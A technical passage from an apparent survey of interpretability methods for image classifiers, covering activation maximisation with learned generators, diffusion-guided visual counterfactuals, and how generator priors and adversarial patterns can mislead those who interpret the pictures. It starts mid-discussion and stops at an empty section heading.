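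Picture quality also fell when the classifier had learned less. Networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet reached validation accuracies of 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for the standard network, and their pictures were recognisable but worse. Within a single network, however, the classes with the lowest accuracy had pictures as good as those with the highest, perhaps because the network was confusing near-identical classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

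Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between a picture's activation and how recognisable it was. They chose λ, the step size and the number of steps by trying random settings and keeping those that gave the best-looking pictures. The published pictures therefore depend on both the objective and settings that people chose by eye, as they had for the hand-written rules.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020) later measured how high the scores can go in *XDream*. They used the same fc6 generator but replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, which varies a set of codes and keeps those that excite the unit most. For CaffeNet's "goldfish" logit, the search reached 72.42 after 10,000 images. The best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs, a picture of a goldfish, scored 40.55. A search that a generator keeps near realistic images can therefore still score well above any of the photographs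 tested.

Xiao and Kreiman also found that several generators trained on different layers reached similar activations. This may count against the claim about global structure, because if those generators still differed in coherence, as they had in the 2016 experiments, then fragments and whole objects can excite a unit about equally. But they measured only activation, not how coherent the pictures were.

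### From climbing to sampling

DGN-AM pictures of one class tend to look alike. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, different starting codes nearly always produced a close-up of the plant on a green background. They resemble the nine photographs that activate the unit most, whereas randomly chosen cardoon photographs vary much more. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) therefore changed the aim of the search from finding the single best image to drawing images at random from all the realistic images of the class.

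In symbols, they wanted samples from p(x | c), the distribution of images x given the class c. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm differs only by a constant from log p(x) + log p(c | x), so its gradient has two parts:

∂log p(x | c)/∂x = ∂log p(x)/∂x + ∂log p(c | x)/∂x.

A standard procedure called Langevin sampling turns such a gradient into samples. Each step moves a little way uphill and adds random noise of matching size:

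x_{t+1} = x_t + (σ²/2) ∂log p(x_t | c)/∂x_t + N(0, σ²),

where N(0, σ²) is a random draw from a bell curve with variance σ². The full algorithm then accepts or rejects each step by comparing the probabilities before and after it. That requires p(x) itself, which nobody can compute for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues left the check out, on the grounds that nearly every step passes it when steps are small. They also gave each part its own multiplier:

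x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(c | x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²).

The ε₁ term moves the image towards realistic images of any kind, and the ε₂ term moves it towards images that the classifier assigns to the class. The noise lets the search move from one kind of image to another.

Separate multipliers make the method easier to tune but change what it samples. For small steps, the images follow a distribution proportional to

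p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(c | x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²),

which equals p(x | c) only when both exponents are one. Shrinking the noise raises the exponents, so the probability piles up on the peaks. At ε₃ = 0 the sampler has become ordinary gradient ascent.

Earlier methods are all at that end of the range. A free search also sets ε₁ to zero. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the gradient of log p(x) is proportional to −x, so the ε₁ step is L2 decay. DGN-AM applies the same decay to the code. In the table, ε₂ is 1 throughout, or absorbed into the step size.

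| Method | What the search adjusts | Effect of the prior at each step | Noise ε₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free search | Pixels | None | 0 |
| L2 decay | Pixels | Shrinks the image slightly | 0 |
| Blur and other filters | Pixels | Replaces the image with a filtered version | 0 |
| DGN-AM | Code | Shrinks the code slightly | 0 |
| Plug and Play, best version | Code | Moves towards a more plausible code, with ε₁ = 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

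The derivation also explains an old observation about which score to climb. Simonyan and colleagues had found that pictures came out less distinct when they maximised the softmax probability instead of the logit. Writing s_c for that probability and a_j for the logits, its gradient is

∂s_c/∂x = s_c (∂a_c/∂x − Σ_j s_j ∂a_j/∂x).

At the start of a search among 1,000 classes, s_c may be near 0.001, which makes the gradient about a thousandth of the bracketed term. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor s_c and leaves the bracketed term, which still lowers the scores of competing classes, unlike the gradient of the plain logit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend the log-probability, which the sampling formula also requires.

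A sampler and a maximiser can give very different results even when both work perfectly. For example, if a code consists of 4,096 independent values, each following a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, the most probable code is all zeros. Yet nearly every random sample lies about √4096 = 64 units away from it, so the most probable code is unlike almost any sample. Similarly, the cardoon picture with the highest score need not be typical.

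In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues measured how much variety a search for a single maximally activating image can miss. They optimised a batch of images together, maximising the sum of their activations plus a reward for the distance between the two most similar images. In an intermediate layer of VGG-19, a convolutional network, this put the images between 2 and 100 times further apart while lowering average activation by no more than 10%. Ordinary searches started from different random images had missed most of that variety. The units studied lie well below the output layer, so the figures do not apply to class logits, but they show that a unit can respond to more than one kind of image even when searches return near-identical pictures.

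### A learned prior on codes

The sampler needs the gradient of log p(x), which Nguyen and colleagues estimated with a denoising autoencoder. This is a network R trained to restore images after someone has added noise. For small noise of variance σ²,

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ².

A denoiser's correction to an image points towards more probable images. Applying this correction to pixels gradually blurred the images and changed them very little in hundreds of steps.

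They then moved the search to fc6 codes, as in DGN-AM, and trained a denoiser on the codes. The pictures were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's, probably because the denoiser had learned the distribution of codes poorly. Their better solution uses the networks already at hand. The generator turns a code into an image, and the lower part of the classifier turns that image back into a code. This gives the update

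y_{t+1} = y_t + ε₁ [E(G(y_t)) − y_t] + ε₂ ∂log p(c | G(y_t))/∂y_t + N(0, ε₃²).

The bracket is the difference between the code after the round trip and the code before it. If a code is unlike those of real photographs, G may still produce a fairly realistic image from it. That image has a more plausible code, and the update moves towards it. Like clipping, this discourages implausible codes, but it does so with a gradual pull instead of fixed limits, and it takes account of combinations of values instead of limiting each value separately.

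The results were much more varied. For "volcano" they included dormant and erupting mountains, one peak or two, glaciers and forests, by day and by night. When the search started from a photograph of a planetarium, it stayed on one picture with ε₁ at zero and moved from one planetarium to another with a small ε₁. A large ε₁ overrode the classifier and produced generic images of no particular class.

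The noise contributed almost nothing to this. In the version with the best pictures, the noise level ε₃ was 10⁻¹⁷, while the code values average around 10. More noise often made the pictures worse without speeding up the search. Nguyen and colleagues had also trained this version's generator without adding noise, so the formula that links a denoiser to log p does not strictly apply. The method is better understood as a climb with a learned correction than as a true sampler, so the share of erupting volcanoes in its results does not estimate their share among realistic images that the classifier calls "volcano".

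The generated images are still much less varied than photographs. Structural similarity between images of the same class, which is lower when the images are more varied, averaged 0.23 for the generated images and 0.10 for real ImageNet images. A separate classifier, Google's Inception network, assigned the intended label to 59.6% of the generated images and 76.1% of the real ones.

### Where the constraint leaks and where it binds

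A generator restricts the search to images it can produce, but these need not be realistic. In their goldfish example, Xiao and Kreiman started from random codes that produced noise patterns. They also found codes that make the generator approximate arbitrary target images. The generator can therefore produce much more than natural images, and the search stays near photographs only if something keeps the code in a suitable range.

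The generator can tolerate codes slightly outside the range it saw in training. Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the codes of real photographs, and the generated images degraded only when the noise exceeded about 20% of the average fc6 activation. They suggest that adversarial training pushes many nearby codes towards the same realistic images. However, a long search for a high score can move the code further outside the training range.

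Their experiment with captions shows most clearly that the search can still produce unrecognisable images. They replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, and searched for images that would make a chosen sentence likely. Many results were reasonable, but some had high-scoring captions and no recognisable content, even though the search used the same generator and learned prior on codes. They suggest possible explanations, including conflicting gradients from the 10 to 15 words of a caption and a captioning network that is easy to fool. Whatever the cause, the generator could draw unrecognisable images, and the prior did not keep the search away from them.

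The generator can also restrict the search too much. The caption search failed to produce good pictures of people or giraffes, which are not categories in ImageNet. When Nguyen and colleagues applied DGN-AM to units inside the network, it drew the faces of humans and other animals badly, although searches using hand-written rules had produced recognisable faces for some of the same units. A search may therefore fail to produce a face because of the generator's limits. Training G to reconstruct images helps it cover more kinds of image, since it has to redraw every training photograph, whereas a generator trained only to make images look real may leave out whole kinds. G can also draw some things outside its training classes. With a classifier trained on 205 kinds of scene, the ImageNet generator drew convincing ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas that it had never had to reproduce.

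Changing the classifier's architecture reduced image quality more than changing its training images did. DGN-AM produced its best images for CaffeNet, worse ones for the 22-layer GoogLeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. GoogLeNet and ResNet are both good classifiers, with the correct label among their top five guesses for 88.9% and 93.3% of photographs respectively, so the decline in image quality is weak evidence about what they have learned. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that quality may fall because the classifier is less like the network that the generator inverts, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

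There is a simple reason why CaffeNet should have an advantage. Its score for an image is Φ(x) = T(E(x)), where E computes the fc6 code and T stands for the layers above. If G inverts E well, then E(G(y)) is close to y, and

Φ(G(y)) = T(E(G(y))) ≈ T(y).

The search is then close to choosing fc6 activations directly, and the generator turns them into an image. The search can't set activations this directly in GoogLeNet or ResNet, and features those networks rely on may have no clear counterpart among the 4,096 code values. Xiao and Kreiman's results fit this account better than the one about gradients. They searched without gradients and, for most units in networks of up to 269 layers, found images that produced higher activations than any ImageNet photograph. The generator could therefore produce high-scoring images for these networks, though the images may not accurately show what the networks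 had learned.

This makes it risky to compare classifiers by their pictures. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list a prior biased towards one network as an open problem, and add that different architectures often need different search settings. One could train a new generator to invert each classifier, but that takes a lot of computation, and differences between the generators could be mistaken for differences between the classifiers.

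Later work has kept the fixed generator and classifier but changed the code. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for words in a text prompt, which a diffusion model turns into an image. *Structured Visual Landscape* (Zhao and Wang, 2026) avoids a separate search for every image by training a code space in which images that strongly excite a chosen unit gather around one centre and images that suppress it gather around another. The method then moves an existing image's code towards one of the centres. When tested on seven regions of the human visual cortex, it lowered predicted activity further than a recent diffusion method in all of them, but raised it further in only three. Because the unit's responses shape this code space, the prior is no longer independent of the unit, and it is harder to tell whether a feature in the picture comes from the prior or the unit.

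## Steering diffusion models with a classifier

The generator that Nguyen and colleagues used drew people and giraffes badly, and a search could still make it produce unrecognisable pictures. Much of the later work uses diffusion models. These generators start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, so a classifier can influence the picture at each step. Stable Diffusion, one of the most widely used, was trained on a very large collection of captioned images and can generate far more than the ImageNet classes.

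### From noise to a picture

Training starts by adding noise to photographs. A photograph x_0 at noise level t becomes

x_t = √ᾱ_t x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε,

where ε is random noise and ᾱ_t falls from almost one to almost zero as t rises from 1 to T. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, for example, the photograph has a tenth of its original contrast and the noise is nearly at full strength. A network receives x_t and t and learns to predict the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), and the noise that was really there.

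To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little of it, and repeats until it reaches x_0. The early steps largely determine the layout, and the later ones fill in detail.

Nguyen and colleagues had already used a denoiser to estimate the gradient of log p(x), but on pixels it mostly blurred the images. Their formula held only for small amounts of noise. A diffusion model covers every level from faint grain to pure static, and its prediction gives the gradient at each of them:

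∇log p(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t).

Stable Diffusion takes a text prompt as input and runs this process on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

### Adding the classifier's gradient

Classifier guidance adds a second gradient at every step:

∇log p(x_t | y) = ∇log p(x_t) + s ∇log p(y | x_t),

where y is the target class and s is the guidance strength. With s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, as in the 2016 sampler. In practice, the sampler makes the equivalent change to the predicted noise:

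ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s √(1 − ᾱ_t) ∇log p(y | x_t).

As with the 2016 multipliers, s acts as an exponent, so each step favours images in proportion to p(x_t) p(y | x_t)^s. Take two equally realistic images to which the classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. With s = 1 the guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.8, and with s = 10 by a factor of about 357. (The finished pictures follow these proportions only roughly.)

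The term p(y | x_t) is the probability of a class given a noisy image, but an ordinary classifier is trained on clean photographs. For most of the process, its input would be close to static, which classifiers often label with high confidence. The gradient then shows how to raise the score of that static, which may have little to do with how the finished picture should look. Training a classifier on images at every noise level works well for generating pictures, but it is a poor way to examine an existing classifier, because the guide is then a different network that may rely on different features.

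The classifier under study therefore needs clean images. Rearranging the formula for x_t gives an estimate of one at any step:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √ᾱ_t.

This estimate approximates the average of all the photographs that could lie beneath the noise, so it is blurry at first and sharpens later. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) scores the estimate with the classifier and multiplies the resulting gradient by s/√ᾱ_t to guide the noisy image. It treats the predicted noise as if it did not depend on x_t, which saves a pass back through the denoiser. This also means that the pixel gradient reaches the noisy image without the filtering that the 2016 generator provided.

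The quick estimate was not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues built on DiME, a 2022 method that runs a separate denoising process at every step to obtain a clean image. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that DiME needs about 1,800 steps for each result. When Guo and colleagues replaced those inner runs with the one-step formula, the share of face photographs whose label they managed to change fell from 97.2% to 55.2%. Increasing s from 1 to 8 raised the share to 100% but produced visible artefacts, which disappeared only when they also confined the changes to small areas. Their s differs slightly from the s in the formula above, because it multiplies the penalties for departing from the original photograph as well as the classifier's gradient.

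The other remedy is to run the denoising to the end, score the finished picture, and carry the gradient back through the whole chain.

### Searching through the whole chain

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, took this second route with Stable Diffusion. Many samplers add fresh noise at each step, which would make the result vary from run to run. They used a sampler called DDIM that adds none:

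z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε̂) / √ᾱ_t + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) ε̂.

The fraction is the estimated clean latent, and the last term adds the predicted noise back at the next lower noise level. The finished picture is then a fixed function of the inputs, as the 2016 generator's picture was of its code.

The inputs that the search adjusts are the starting noise z_T, a text input C_t for each step, and an "empty prompt" input ∅_t for each step. Stable Diffusion needs the last two because it strengthens the effect of a prompt by exaggerating the difference between its predictions with and without one:

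ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, C_t) + w [ε_θ(z_t, t, C_t) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅_t)],

with w = 3 in these experiments. In each round, the search runs all the steps, decodes the picture, scores it, and carries the gradient back to the inputs. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so the program recomputes them on the way back. When searching for pictures on which two classifiers disagree, Augustin and colleagues used 25 denoising steps and 15 rounds.

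The procedure serves three purposes, which differ only in the score and the starting point. Here φ_n is the activation of unit n, p_f and p_g are the probabilities given by classifiers f and g, and d is a distance from the original photograph.

| Aim | Quantity maximised | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Excite a unit | φ_n | A prompt naming an object found in the photographs that excite the unit most |
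| Split two classifiers | p_f(y) − p_g(y) | "A photograph of a" and the class name |
| Change one photograph's label | log p_f(y) − d | The photograph, with the new class name swapped into its caption |

The search adjusts more numbers than the picture contains. Stable Diffusion represents a prompt as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, and two such inputs for each of 25 steps come to almost three million numbers, while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. The pictures stay realistic because of how the denoiser and decoder use these inputs, and because the search starts from a sensible prompt and doesn't go far. The starting noise hardly changes, since its values have a standard deviation of one and, with the published step size, 15 rounds can shift each of them by only about 0.004. Most of the visible change probably comes through the text inputs.

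### What the DiG-IN pictures showed

Augustin and colleagues searched for pictures that strongly activate four units in the last layer of an SE-ResNet, a convolutional classifier. All four units respond to water, but each responded strongly only to its own kind of water, not to the pictures made for the other three. The starting prompt already names an object, so finding water in the pictures is weak evidence. The differences in how the units respond to each other's pictures are better evidence.

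They also started from real photographs. Earlier work on a ResNet-50 had identified one unit as a spurious feature for the class "fiddler crab". Raising the unit's activation added sand to the photograph, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab barely changed, yet the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed dramatically. An older search over pixels reached higher activations for such units, but it produced artificial patterns and mostly lowered the confidence in the class, so it was much worse at showing what the units do in photographs.

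To compare classifiers, they first used two vision transformers of the same design, one of which was robust, meaning it was trained to keep its answer under small worst-case changes to the image. Pictures that only the robust classifier recognised kept the object's shape but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. When they searched for pictures that only the other classifier recognised, the textures became richer and the shapes changed significantly. This agrees with earlier findings that robust training makes a classifier rely more on shape.

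The next pair was an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt and a CLIP model used as a classifier, which picks the class name whose text embedding is closest to the image's. The search found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges it labelled "steel arch bridge", and ordinary spoons on wooden tables it labelled "wooden spoon". Augustin and colleagues then found many real photographs that confirmed the errors with bridges and spoons, though the ConvNeXt also mislabelled some real waffles. In ImageNet's own validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of the viaducts "steel arch bridge". Such searches can find systematic errors that nobody had guessed in advance.

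A search for "tabby cat" images that a ConvNeXt and a vision transformer classify differently produced a close-up of a face with large green eyes, which only the transformer labelled a tabby, and a more distant cat with no eyes, which only the ConvNeXt labelled a tabby. The ConvNeXt gave that label with high confidence, so it did not need eyes to recognize a tabby, at least in that picture. This is a single example, and nobody has shown that the ConvNeXt generally classifies cats without using their eyes.

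### The smallest realistic change

A visual counterfactual is the smallest realistic change to a photograph that gives it a different label. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, state the usual definition for a classifier f with two classes, where the sign of f(x) decides the label:

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to f(x̃) < 0 and x̃ ∈ M.

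Here x is the original photograph, with f(x) > 0, x̃ is the altered one, d is a distance, and M is the natural-image manifold. If removing the snow is enough to change the classifier's output from wolf to husky, the classifier was relying on the snow. A viewer can compare a counterfactual with the original photograph to see exactly what changed, which isn't possible with a picture made from noise.

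The DiG-IN version begins by having another model write a caption. The program then finds the starting noise and empty-prompt inputs that reproduce the photograph, and swaps the old class name in the caption for the new one. To preserve the layout, it reuses a record of which regions of the original each word influenced. It also outlines the object with a mask S, and from there the search raises log p_f(y) while penalising changes to the background:

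d = w_1 ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (z − E(x))‖² + w_2 ‖(1 − S) ⊙ (D(z) − x)‖².

E(x) is the photograph's latent, z is the current latent, D(z) is the picture decoded from z, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The object can change freely. A plain distance over the whole image would allow too little change to a large object and too much change to the area around a small one.

Swapping the class name in the caption is sometimes not enough. In one example, the program replaced "Walker hound" with "redbone", another breed, but the classifier's confidence in "redbone" was 0.00 for the resulting picture. The search then added missing features of the breed, and the confidence rose to 0.99. In a user study with randomly selected images, people rated 76.0% of the DiG-IN counterfactuals as realistic, against 40.4% for DVCE, an earlier diffusion method from the same group. They preferred the DiG-IN version in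 59.5% of cases and DVCE in 18.1%. These ratings measure how good the pictures look, and a text-trained generator can supply some features of a class from its name alone.

When the search altered the misread viaducts until CLIP labeled them correctly, the shape of the arches changed. In this case, CLIP's score seems to depend on a fairly large structural feature, although CLIP puts the boundary between the two classes in the wrong place.

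### Measuring realism and closeness

Most comparisons of counterfactual methods report a flip rate (the share of attempts that change the label) and measures of realism and closeness to the original image. Realism is usually measured by FID, a distance between the statistics of the altered images and those of real ones, so lower values are better. For closeness, a separate network compares the features of each altered image with those of its original, and identical features score 1.

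Guo and colleagues keep the edited image closer to the original photograph by restricting where it can change. At each step, MaskDiME selects the pixels with the largest classifier gradients (the top 5% for smiles and 10% for most other tasks), slightly enlarges the selected areas, and restores the original photograph everywhere else. The table gives their results for the "smiling" label on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and for changes between "sorrel" (a horse) and "zebra" on ImageNet. They used classifiers released with earlier papers and took most of the other methods' figures from earlier papers too. FastDiME is a faster version of DiME, ACE filters the classifier's gradient through a diffusion model, and RCSB edits only a fixed region.

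| Method | FID, smile | Closeness, smile | Flip rate, smile (%) | FID, zebra | Closeness, zebra | Flip rate, zebra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 3.17 | 0.73 | 97.2 | 222.9 | 0.19 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 4.18 | 0.76 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 0.22 | 14.0 |
| ACE | 1.27 | 0.87 | 97.6 | 84.5 | 0.92 | 47.0 |
| RCSB | 2.98 | 0.91 | 99.8 | 8.0 | 0.88 | 94.7 |
| MaskDiME | 0.71 | 0.91 | 100.0 | 32.5 | 0.94 | 99.7 |

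Faces are easy for all of these methods, but their results differ more on the ImageNet pair. MaskDiME flips the classifier's prediction for almost every horse or zebra, but RCSB's pictures are much more realistic by FID. The pixels that MaskDiME leaves untouched improve its FID on faces, which was 15.94 without the masks at the same guidance strength. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified regions can bias FID, and that noisy gradients can misplace the masks on ImageNet.

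Oueslati and colleagues avoid noisy-image classifiers in a different way. Their method, C-VCE, builds a layer into the diffusion model itself that predicts attributes such as "smiling" from the noisy latent, and a user changes the picture by overwriting one of those attributes. A separate classifier marks the regions that may change. Outside them, the sampler replaces the predicted noise with

(x_t − √ᾱ_t x) / √(1 − ᾱ_t),

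which is exactly the noise that separates the current state from the original x, so removing it leads back to the original. On CelebA, C-VCE changed pixels by an average of 0.0156, against 0.0227 for a version of DVCE that works on latents. Realism was similar, with scores of 11.42 and 11.65 on a variant of FID, and the flip rates were 97.9% and 99.8%. The drawback for studying a classifier is that the push towards a smile comes from the diffusion model's own attribute layer. The outside classifier affects only where the change happens, so the picture shows what the diffusion model has learned about smiles more than what the classifier has.

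### Invisible changes in a realistic picture

An invisible change that flipped the label would do extremely well on all these measures, because the picture would still look like a photograph, almost nothing in it would have changed, and the flip would count as a success. Adversarial attacks make such changes by using the gradient of the target score to shift each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score. Guidance uses the same gradient. A generator that rules out unrealistic pictures may still allow faint patterns in realistic ones. A search could therefore raise the score with such a pattern while the viewer credits a visible change that had no effect.

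Augustin and colleagues recognise the resemblance. They report that the diffusion model generally led to meaningful changes, and point out that other researchers use diffusion models to remove adversarial patterns from images. This is reasonable support, but such cleaning works best on patterns made without taking the cleaner into account. The DiG-IN search backpropagates through the denoiser, so it can favour patterns that survive denoising.

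They also averaged the classifier's gradient over 16 random crops of the picture with a little noise added. For a photograph of a house finch and the target "goldfinch", the gradient was scattered without this averaging and concentrated on the bird with it. Because a pattern has to work in many crops at once, the search is less likely to settle on a fragile one.

Searches for disagreement are the most exposed to this objection, because they only need to find a pattern that affects one of the two classifiers. The real photographs resolve the objection for the CLIP errors, because nobody optimised those photographs. The cartoon-like pictures have no similar check, so part of the standard transformer's drop to zero confidence could come from something other than the smooth surfaces.

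Robust classifiers offer another safeguard, because small patterns have little effect on their scores and their gradients tend to follow visible features. DVCE used one to constrain the gradients of the classifier under study. However, as the DiG-IN comparison shows, a robust classifier responds more strongly to smooth surfaces and clear shapes, so it may add structure to the picture that the classifier under study does not use.

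### Checking a flip with a second classifier

Bender and colleagues tested the objection in 2025. They argue that a classifier's score can have small accidental bumps even among realistic images, and that a search for the smallest change will tend to find them. To detect these cases, they trained a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and counted how many of the changes that flipped the classifier's decision also flipped the imitation's. A change that relies on the exact weights of the first network should not flip the second.

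Their own method, SCE, searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier and stops when the real classifier's prediction flips. The table below gives the percentage of flips that transferred to the second network. In two of the tests, they added a copyright tag that tended to appear with smiles. "Squares" are artificial images of a square on a plain background, and Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images in which the classifier is used to detect tumours.

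| Task and classifier | DiME | FastDiME | ACE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, ResNet-18 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 80.4 | 97.8 |
| Smiling with tag, ResNet-18 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 55.9 | 100.0 |
| Smiling with tag, vision transformer | 15.6 | 10.7 | 54.6 | 63.9 |
| Squares, ResNet-18 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 29.2 | 100.0 |

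Experiments support the objection. On smiles with the tag, DiME flipped the ResNet-18 in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those flips transferred. ACE's 100% transfer rate on squares means little, because it flipped only 3.4% of them. MaskDiME was not in this comparison, but its 100% flip rate needs the same check. It uses the same kind of gradient as DiME, and its masks select the pixels where that gradient is largest, which is also where an adversarial pattern would have the most effect.

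Removing the diffusion model from SCE lowered the transfer rate on squares from 96.1% to 41.4%, so the diffusion model filters out many adversarial changes. DiME and FastDiME also use diffusion models but have low transfer rates, so a diffusion model does not filter out all such changes. The test may favour SCE somewhat, since SCE searches on one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another.

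Transfer is also an imperfect sign of a meaningful change. Some adversarial patterns work on many networks, as the fooling images of 2014 did. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, found that SCE often flipped the "blond" label by painting masks and textures onto faces, and 96.5% of its flips still transferred. They therefore give more weight to a practical test. The counterfactuals that changed only an irrelevant feature go back into the training set with their original label, the classifier trains a little more, and the gain is

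(accuracy after − accuracy before) / error rate before,

measured on real photographs in which the irrelevant feature no longer predicts the class. An improvement from 80% to 90% would be a gain of 50%. For blond hair, SCE's gain was 23.4%, while their new method, DiDAE, reached 35.5% with a lower transfer rate of 82.7%. On squares SCE was ahead, with 90.6% against 77.0%.

Bender and colleagues' own figures cast some doubt on their claim that adversarial patterns cannot inflate the gain because a classifier learns nothing from a meaningless change. On squares, only 8.0% of DiME's attempts produced a flip that transferred, yet its gain was 69.1%. In the 2025 comparison, DiME's gain on the same kind of images was 9.3%, with a similar transfer rate. A few good counterfactuals may be enough for a high gain, or the result may depend heavily on the retraining procedure. In either case, a high gain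 does not show that most of the pictures are faithful to the classifier.

### Limiting what the decoder can draw

A stricter safeguard is to keep the classifier's gradient out of the search altogether. DiDAE describes a photograph by the features of a fixed network such as CLIP, which it splits into components, and changes one component at a time:

z' = z + (c'_k − c_k) v_k,

where v_k is the direction of component k, c_k its present value, and c'_k the highest or lowest value found in a set of validation photographs. A diffusion decoder then draws the picture for z'. No step adjusts pixels to suit the classifier, so there is little opportunity for a pattern tuned to its weights to build up. The search over words in *DEXTER* should have a similar advantage, since a short prompt cannot specify faint differences between pixels.

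Bender and colleagues then ran the real classifier on the decoded picture and measured its features again to confirm that the intended component had moved. For a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, a simple approximation predicted that changing the component for jets of water would flip 444 photographs. After decoding, 109 of them flipped, and 92 of those also passed the check on the component. Another component would have ranked second by predicted flips, with 309, but only 4 were confirmed. Many edits to ImageNet photographs redrew the whole scene, so even when an edit passed the check, something other than the chosen component could have caused the flip.

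Strict limits can also hide what the classifier responds to. Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The latent version of DVCE flipped the "beard" label in 74.8% of cases, but the facial hair looked pasted on. C-VCE flipped it in 1.3%, because its diffusion model had learned that beards and female faces hardly ever occur together and left the faces mostly unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues consider this an advantage because the pictures stay plausible. But the classifier may well respond to a beard on any face, and a search using this generator would almost never produce a picture that shows this.

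## Separating what the classifier knows from what the generator adds

The correlations that keep a generator from drawing beards on women can also make it add things to a picture. If spotted coats nearly always come with legs in the training photographs, a search for spots alone may return the whole animal, and a viewer will think the classifier detects legs too. *Feature Visualization* described a trade-off in 2017 between avoiding such misleading correlations and producing realistic pictures. Weak constraints avoid the correlations but produce pictures unlike those found in real use, and strengthening the constraints makes the pictures more realistic at the risk of bringing the correlations back.

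### A calculation with spots and legs

A small illustration with invented numbers shows how bad the confusion can get. Let x₁ measure how much spotted coat a picture shows and x₂ how much of the legs, both counted from the average over realistic images. Each has a variance of one, and the correlation between them is 0.9. If they follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, log p(x) equals −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant, where the matrix Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. With a classifier score of w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the search maximises

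w·x − (λ/2) xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

At the peak the gradient, w − λΣ⁻¹x, is zero, so

x* = Σw/λ.

The table compares a classifier that responds only to spots with one that responds equally to spots and legs. Each picture is a pair (spots, legs), in multiples of 1/λ.

| Weights w | Picture, correlation 0.9 | Picture, correlation 0 | Fall in score when legs in the 0.9 picture are set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spots only: (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | None |
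| Spots and legs: (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | Half |

With the correlated prior, both searches return an animal with legs, although the first classifier ignores legs. Changing λ does not fix this, because it scales spots and legs by the same factor. With no correlation, which corresponds to the plain penalty on large pixel values, the picture is proportional to w. This is why the beetles that Yosinski and colleagues found with little more than a blur counted as evidence about the classifier.

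The same calculation works for a linear generator, x = Jy. If the search penalises (λ/2)‖y‖², the best picture is JJᵀw/λ, so JJᵀ replaces Σ. Real generators are not linear, and they can rule out some combinations instead of only penalising them, but they add correlations to the picture in much the same way.

In principle, one could undo the effect by computing w = λΣ⁻¹x*. But this requires Σ, which nobody can write down for photographs, and it magnifies small errors. In the example, reading the first picture as (1, 0.92) instead of (1, 0.9) changes the recovered weights from (1, 0) to about (0.91, 0.11), so the classifier wrongly appears to use legs.

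The figure of 0.9 is arbitrary, but features of real photographs do predict one another surprisingly well. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear detectors on the activations of a ResNet-50 for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "car". They then trained a second detector for each concept without any examples of it, using images that the first detector had wrongly flagged. The second detectors still recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first detectors and 50% for guessing. Features that merely accompany a concept therefore predicted it nearly as well as the features the first detectors used.

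In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues gave one argument for synthesising pictures. A photograph of a lawn mower on grass does not show whether a unit responds to the grass. If a synthetic picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, they reasoned, we can be more confident that it does. This holds if the picture's parts are independent, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns could add grass whether or not the unit responds to it.

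### Retraining the classifier and keeping the generator

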